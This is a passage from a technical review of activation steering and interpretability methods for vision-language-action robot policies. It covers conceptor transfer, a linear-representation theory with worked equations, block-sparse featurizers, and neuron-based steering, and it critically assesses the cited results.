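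A second transfer lowered success. With moved objects, π0.5 often picked up butter instead of alphabet soup, and steering raised its success from 39.3% to 90.0%. When Lei and colleagues used this vector for the soup task with a changed background, success was 46%, compared with an unsteered average of 59.3%. They point out that the robot confused the soup with salad dressing there, so the correction for butter didn't apply. The vector may also have encoded the soup's new position, in which case it would send the arm to the wrong place in the original layout.

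The evidence that COAST transfers between tasks is hard to interpret. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* describes transfer to new tasks with similar failures and attributes it to structure that failures share across tasks. Consistent with this, conceptors transferred somewhat better when the failures of two tasks varied along similar directions, with a correlation of 0.30 on LIBERO-Long and 0.49 on RoboCasa. But some of the printed gains are impossible. Unsteered π0.5 completed the soup and cream cheese task in 80% of rollouts, and the transfer table lists a gain of 67 points from another task's conceptor, which would bring its success rate to 147%. Miao and colleagues also report that successes cluster together across tasks while failures spread into separate regions, which seems to contradict their explanation.

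Oh and colleagues ran the most systematic test on held-out tasks. They measured how far activations point along the $\Delta b$ vectors and trained a probe on 70% of a benchmark's tasks to predict success from these measurements. On the remaining tasks, the probe's AUROC for the base policy was between 98.6% and 99.6% on the three LIBERO suites and ManiSkill, and 74.2% on MetaWorld. However, they averaged the measurements over whole episodes, so part of the score may come from failed episodes lasting longer, as with the progress probe.

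They then steered the policy after reinforcement learning, intervening only when a reading differed from its average in successful episodes. Success on tasks held out from the probe rose by 2 to 4 points on all five benchmarks, while random vectors gave no consistent gain. The policy had already practised these tasks, because the reinforcement learning that produced $\Delta b$ had covered the whole benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the direction would help with a task the robot has never practised.

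In another experiment, they trained a separate policy on each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Tasks with similar shift vectors tended to benefit from the same policies, with an average correlation of 0.50. This suggests that the best correction depends partly on the task, even though all ten tasks involve putting a bowl on a plate.

Detecting failure seems to generalise more easily than correcting it. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) notes that SAFE, a classifier trained on a policy's internal activations, can detect failures across tasks and policies but doesn't correct them. Many failures look alike in a model's activations because the arm stalls or the gripper closes on nothing. But the right correction depends on whether the robot chose the wrong object, missed its grasp or got caught on a drawer handle.

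## Whether a concept is a single direction

Most steering methods treat a concept such as height as one direction and move activations along it, but conceptors rescale many directions at once. A fixed direction will work only some of the time if height or an object's identity takes up several dimensions, or if the right direction changes with the robot's situation.

### A theory of linear reading for robots

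*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (September 2026) makes the most developed case for linear directions. Jeong, Choi and colleagues start by noting that a text model's direction for "French" can stay the same throughout a sentence, but a mug's height changes as the robot moves. Choosing a movement requires predicting where the mug will be afterwards.

Their model of a VLA policy connects activations, actions and physics. Let $x$ be the physical state, meaning the positions of the arm and the objects. Through the camera, $x$ produces the activations $\lambda(x)$, and from these the policy generates an action chunk $u$. Executing the chunk changes the state to $F_u(x)$. If $\psi$ is a quantity such as the mug's height, an ordinary probe estimates its present value, $\psi(x)$. Jeong and colleagues instead call a quantity linearly readable if the activations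 give its future value for every possible chunk:

$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(u).$$

The direction $\gamma(u)$ depends on the chunk, so even in this defence of linearity, a quantity has a different direction for each movement the robot might make.

Their example is a small vehicle with sideways position $p$, heading $\theta$, forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$. Its sideways position changes at the rate $\theta v$, so after a chunk of length $H$ it is

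$$p(H) = p + \theta\int_0^H v\,dt + \iint_{t_1\le t_2}\omega(t_1)\,v(t_2)\,dt_1\,dt_2.$$

The single integral is the distance driven, and the double integral measures how much turning came before the driving. Suppose the vehicle starts at $p = 0$ with a heading of 0.1, then drives one metre in one second while turning at a constant rate of 0.2. The integrals are 1 and 0.1, so it ends up $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.1 = 0.2$ metres to the side. This result is the dot product of $(p, \theta, 1)$, which depends only on the state, and $(1, 1, 0.1)$, which depends only on the chunk, even though the motion itself isn't linear because it multiplies heading by speed.

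The main theorem extends this to other systems. For any finite set of quantities and any tolerance, some finite list of activations allows a linear reading of every quantity within that tolerance. The proof expands the future value in a Chen–Fliess series, a relative of the Taylor series:

$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \sum_I c_I(x)\,S_I(u).$$

Each coefficient $c_I$ depends only on the state. Each $S_I$ is an integral of the commands like those in the example, and together these integrals form the chunk's signature. Under the theorem's assumptions, the terms of order $k$ add up to at most $Cq^k$, with $q$ below 1. Stopping after order $N$ therefore leaves an error of at most

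$$\frac{C\,q^{N+1}}{1-q},$$

which becomes as small as desired when $N$ grows. The remaining coefficients serve as the activations, and the matching integrals serve as the probe's direction.

The proof shows that such activations exist, but they may be impractically large. With $C = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, an error below 0.01 requires terms up to order 7. For an arm with seven command components, the construction needs about 2.4 million coefficients per quantity, while OpenVLA has 4,096 activations per token position. A real system may need far fewer coefficients, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

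### How linear reading leads to linear steering

A good reading doesn't guarantee good steering, so Jeong and colleagues add an assumption about how the policy chooses its movements. The probability of a chunk has to be

$$\pi_\lambda(u) \propto \mu(u)\,e^{\lambda\cdot S(u)},$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed preference among chunks. If the quantity is exactly readable, there is a direction in which steering with strength $\alpha$ multiplies each chunk's probability by $e^{\alpha\psi(F_u(x))}$, before rescaling. Steering towards "high" then makes a chunk more likely the higher it leaves the mug.

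Let $J(\alpha)$ be the average outcome under steering. It is a ratio of two weighted sums, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\alpha} = E[\psi^2] - E[\psi]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\psi).$$

A variance is never negative, so stronger steering can't lower the average. Suppose a policy is equally likely to lift a mug by 0, 5 or 10 centimetres. At $\alpha = 0.1$ per centimetre, the three weights are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, and the average lift rises from 5 to 6.6 centimetres. If every chunk lifts the mug by exactly 5 centimetres, the variance is zero and steering has no effect at any strength. In this theory, steering can only change the probabilities of movements the policy might already make. This is also the most likely explanation for the "low" neurons that Häon and colleagues found.

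In a simulation of the vehicle with 671 candidate chunks, the average sideways position rose from 0 to 0.134 at $\alpha = 4$ and 0.255 at $\alpha = 8$, and levelled off at 0.688 for very large $\alpha$. The simulation confirms the algebra, but Jeong and colleagues built the vehicle's activations to satisfy the theorem.

### Reading and steering OpenVLA-OFT

The test on a trained model used OpenVLA-OFT and one LIBERO-Long task, in which the robot puts a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on two plates. Jeong and colleagues saved 788 moments from 50 starting layouts. They reset the simulator to 404 of these moments and executed 32 chunks from each, the model's own and 31 variations of it.

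A probe for the mugs' present heights predicted their heights after the chunk with an $R^2$ of only 0.64 and 0.62. A probe that also took the chunk into account reached 0.95 and 0.96, and replacing its linear parts with small neural networks added at most 0.01. Taking the chunk into account raised $R^2$ less for the mugs' horizontal positions, by at most 0.14.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects. The model may not be predicting anything, though. If the activations encode only whether the gripper is holding the mug, a probe fitted to the simulator's results could itself learn that lifting the gripper then lifts the mug.

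Steering changed the activations just before the action head, the small network that outputs the movements. For each direction, the table shows how many millimetres a quantity changed after one chunk between steering strengths of −8 and 8. Positive values mean the quantity changed as intended.

| Quantity to increase | Probe direction converted through the head | Probe direction without conversion | Direction for the present value | Random |
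|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| White mug's height | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's height | +11.2 | +5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug's closeness to its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's closeness to its plate | +12.2 | +9.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| Gripper's closeness to white mug | +8.9 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Gripper's closeness to yellow-and-white mug | +9.3 | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

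The converted direction worked at 138 of 140 test moments and almost matched the best local direction, which the researchers found by trying small changes in the simulator. An ordinary probe supplies the direction for the present value, and that direction lowered the gripper when it should have raised it. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the policy may be compensating for an error in its height estimate, but they haven't tested this.

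These results support a direction for "high" that researchers recalculate at every moment, rather than one permanent direction, because the head's derivatives change with the activations. The task is also easier because only the action head comes after the intervention. Changing activations there is close to editing the movement itself, which software could do directly with the same probe.

In closed loop, the effect built up over six chunks, or 2.4 seconds. In one episode, the gripper ended 9 centimetres from the white mug when steered towards it, 11.8 without steering and 20 when steered away. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug reduced the gripper's distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 centimetres. This changed the path, but the arm still headed for the white mug. The experiment has no reported success rates and didn't involve a physical robot.

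### Assumptions that trained models may break

The theorem about reading requires smooth physics, bounded commands and a short enough chunk, but manipulation often isn't smooth. A mug stays still until the gripper touches it, then suddenly moves, and a series expansion around the moment before contact can't predict that jump. The theory also treats the activations as a function of the physical state, but two states can produce the same camera image when the arm hides an object.

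The steering theorem is more fragile because it requires an exact reading and a policy with the exponential form. OpenVLA-OFT always outputs the same chunk for the same activations, so there is no variance to exploit, and Jeong and colleagues say the theorem's mechanism doesn't apply to it. π0.5 produces varied chunks, but nothing in flow matching ensures that their probabilities have the exponential form. The theory also doesn't yet establish how much error steering can tolerate in the reading.

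### Features with several dimensions

Some quantities can't be represented along a single direction. Suppose a model stores the angle of a joint as the two numbers $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. Turning the joint from 0 to 90 degrees changes them by $(-1, 1)$, while turning it from 180 to 90 degrees changes them by $(1, 1)$. The vector needed to reach 90 degrees depends on the starting angle, even though two dimensions represent the angle exactly.

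Block-sparse featurizers are designed for such cases. Fel, Kowal and Byun introduced them on vision models, where they found that most concepts take up several dimensions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) applies them to VLA models. Like a sparse autoencoder, the network rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned parts, but each part is a small space instead of a direction:

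$$\hat x = \sum_g z_g D_g.$$

Here $z_g$ is a vector of $b$ numbers and $D_g$ contains $b$ directions. The network keeps the blocks with the longest $z_g$ and sets the others to zero. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly a feature is present, and its position within the block can represent something else, such as how far the gripper is open. With $b = 1$, the method is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

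The researchers mostly used three-dimensional blocks and kept 21 per activation, while the autoencoders kept 63 single directions, so both had 63 active coordinates. They trained both on the same activations, without averaging over tokens. A variant gives more weight to errors that change the probability of the model's actions, because an autoencoder can reproduce nearly all the variance and still lose the information that controls the arm.

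In π0.5, one block tracks the gripper's position in space during an episode, even though the model receives joint angles rather than this position. Another block responds to containers in both the camera images and the instruction, and represents related words in different parts of the block. Ordinary autoencoders split several such concepts across multiple features. When each block had 16 dimensions, the activations effectively used about five.

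### Comparing blocks with single directions

The steering comparison used MolmoAct2, a VLA model that had to choose between two objects at opposite ends of a table. For each pair, the researchers searched for a small set of features that would redirect the arm to the other object. They then used new scenes or instructions to compare the resulting shift in the predicted path with the shift from copying in the full activations. The "dimensions" column gives the number of blocks times three.

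| Activations changed | Blocks | Dimensions | Shift achieved by blocks | Single directions | Shift achieved by directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name, layer 3 | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 20.40 | 61.2 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action-readout token, layer 23 | 1.00 | 3 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer features at the first two places, but each block feature has three coordinates, and single directions needed fewer dimensions everywhere. Single directions also transferred clearly better at the image patches. At layer 23, where the model represents the place to reach for, a single direction was almost as good as copying the full activations. Blocks did better on two other measures, how well one feature predicts the robot's state and how much deleting it changes the movement, but these measures also favor a feature with three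 coordinates over one with a single coordinate.

The closed-loop results favour blocks more clearly. In the redirection test, with the objects and basket placed at random in every trial, the robot completed the task in 45 of 60 trials with single directions and 56 with blocks. It went for the new object in 53 trials with single directions and in all 60 with blocks. The difference in completed tasks is unlikely to be chance, but blocks again changed more dimensions, about seven compared with 2.5. The intervention replaces part of one noun's activation with the other noun's, so changing more dimensions brings it closer to replacing the word. Allowing the autoencoder seven directions would show whether the blocks themselves matter.

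None of these tests moves an activation gradually within a block, for instance to open the gripper halfway. Doing so would most directly demonstrate control that one direction can't provide. The researchers tested the changes to image patches and target positions only on predicted paths. Using them in closed loop would require tracking the objects as they move.

Blocks have a more practical advantage in another application, filtering fine-tuning data. The three-dimensional π0.5 feature for recovery from failed grasps responded at 56 of 81 labelled recovery moments and at none of 25 successful grasps. The researchers left out the DROID moments this feature selected, which removed 1.38% of the action tokens from fine-tuning. They also selected the same number of frames with other methods, including a single direction fitted to separate the same recovery moments from other frames. They tested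 the resulting policies on a physical robot by closing the gripper too early and timing how long it took to reopen.

| How the researchers chose the data to leave out | Time to reopen (15 trials) | Success without interference (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Random frames | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Single direction | 5.01 s | 65% |
| Estimated influence on recovery | 5.74 s | 100% |
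| Three-dimensional feature | 12.93 s | 100% |

The three-dimensional feature found the data that mattered for recovery much better than the single direction did. The paper's text gives different times, 1.89 and 14.25 seconds, from five trials per method, but the conclusion is the same. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, because the single direction used activations averaged over tokens, while the block used each token's activations separately, and because the researchers didn't test a feature from an ordinary autoencoder. They also didn't steer the robot with the recovery feature.

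The best choice therefore depends on the intervention. A recalculated direction is enough for small changes in height or distance, and a fixed one can redirect a reach when applied close to the output. A subspace may suit angles, positions and the many appearances of an object better. So far, though, blocks have helped more clearly with finding and describing such concepts than with controlling them.

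### Tools that lose their meaning on robot models

Comparisons between directions and subspaces also depend on tools built for text models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that these tools rely on convenient properties of one kind of transformer. It lists seven such properties as cautions A1 to A7 and sorts VLA models into seven architecture types, each of which lacks between two and six of the properties. The abstract lists five of the properties, and experiments and calculations on VLA models provide an example of each.

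A large feature at the last layer of a text model can affect the output because the model has only one residual stream. π0.5 has two residual streams, and Swann and colleagues found that sparse features at the end of its backbone can't affect the arm, even though an autoencoder assigns each of them a precise strength.

A text model also has one unembedding matrix, which turns final activations into words. In π0.5's backbone, multiplying a value vector by this matrix also gives a score for "red", but the expert generates movements without the matrix. Jin and colleagues found that clamping colour neurons with high scores redirected the arm no better than random vectors did.

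The layers of a text model have the same structure, so researchers can compare directions across layers, but OpenVLA-OFT ends in an action head that works differently from the layers before it. Adding the direction for current gripper height raises the probe's reading by an exactly predictable amount, but when Jeong and colleagues tested this, the gripper ended up lower.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation by multiplying the planned change by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. It relies on the fact that text models need only one forward pass for each output token. π0.5 uses ten passes to produce an action chunk, and the gradient from one pass covers only that pass's contribution, leaving out how the altered chunk would affect later passes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* uses attribution patching on π0.5 and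 checks the estimates with activation patching, which actually replaces the activation.

Finally, a question put to a text model often has a verifiable target token, such as "Paris", so the probability of that token is a good measure of whether an intervention worked. In OpenVLA, a drop in the probability of the recorded action token from 90% to 10% does not necessarily mean that the policy has collapsed. The score is the same whether the probability has shifted to the neighbouring bin, which barely changes the movement, or to a bin at the other end of the scale, which reverses it.

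### Neurons as the basic unit

Directions from probes and blocks from featurizers both have to be fitted separately. Neurons are already part of the model, but many researchers gave up on them because each one seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

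In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in language models have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

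Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to text on two very different topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the Gospel of John, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

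None of this late-2026 work tested robot models. If the results carry over to them, they would support Häon and colleagues' use of value vectors but also point to a possible error. The "John" neuron has its effect when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its value vector. Suppose "slow" is first on a robot neuron's word list, but the neuron's activation is normally −2. The neuron then makes "slow" less likely, and clamping its activation to 10 produces an effect it never has in normal operation. Recording the sign of the activation during a few rollouts would reveal this.

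Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds for OpenVLA, its early "up" neurons probably had accurate word lists but failed to move the arm because early layers have little control over upward movement.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering language models. In the closest comparison on a physical robot, by Buurmeijer and colleagues, value vectors nearly matched the linear controller when π0.5 had to choose a glass bowl, but achieved only about half its success rate at grasping a mug by the handle. Differences in how the two methods set their steering strength may explain part of that gap.

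Even neurons with clear meanings may be too numerous to steer a few at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for each token. But the one model they tested for this activates only some of its parts for each token. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the active parts of each layer raised its prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 language models and found that the Gemma 3 models, which use all their neurons for every token, had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9%. PaliGemma's language part also uses all its neurons. At 21.5%, it would need about 63,000 of its 295,000 neurons for each token, whereas the robot experiments clamped six.
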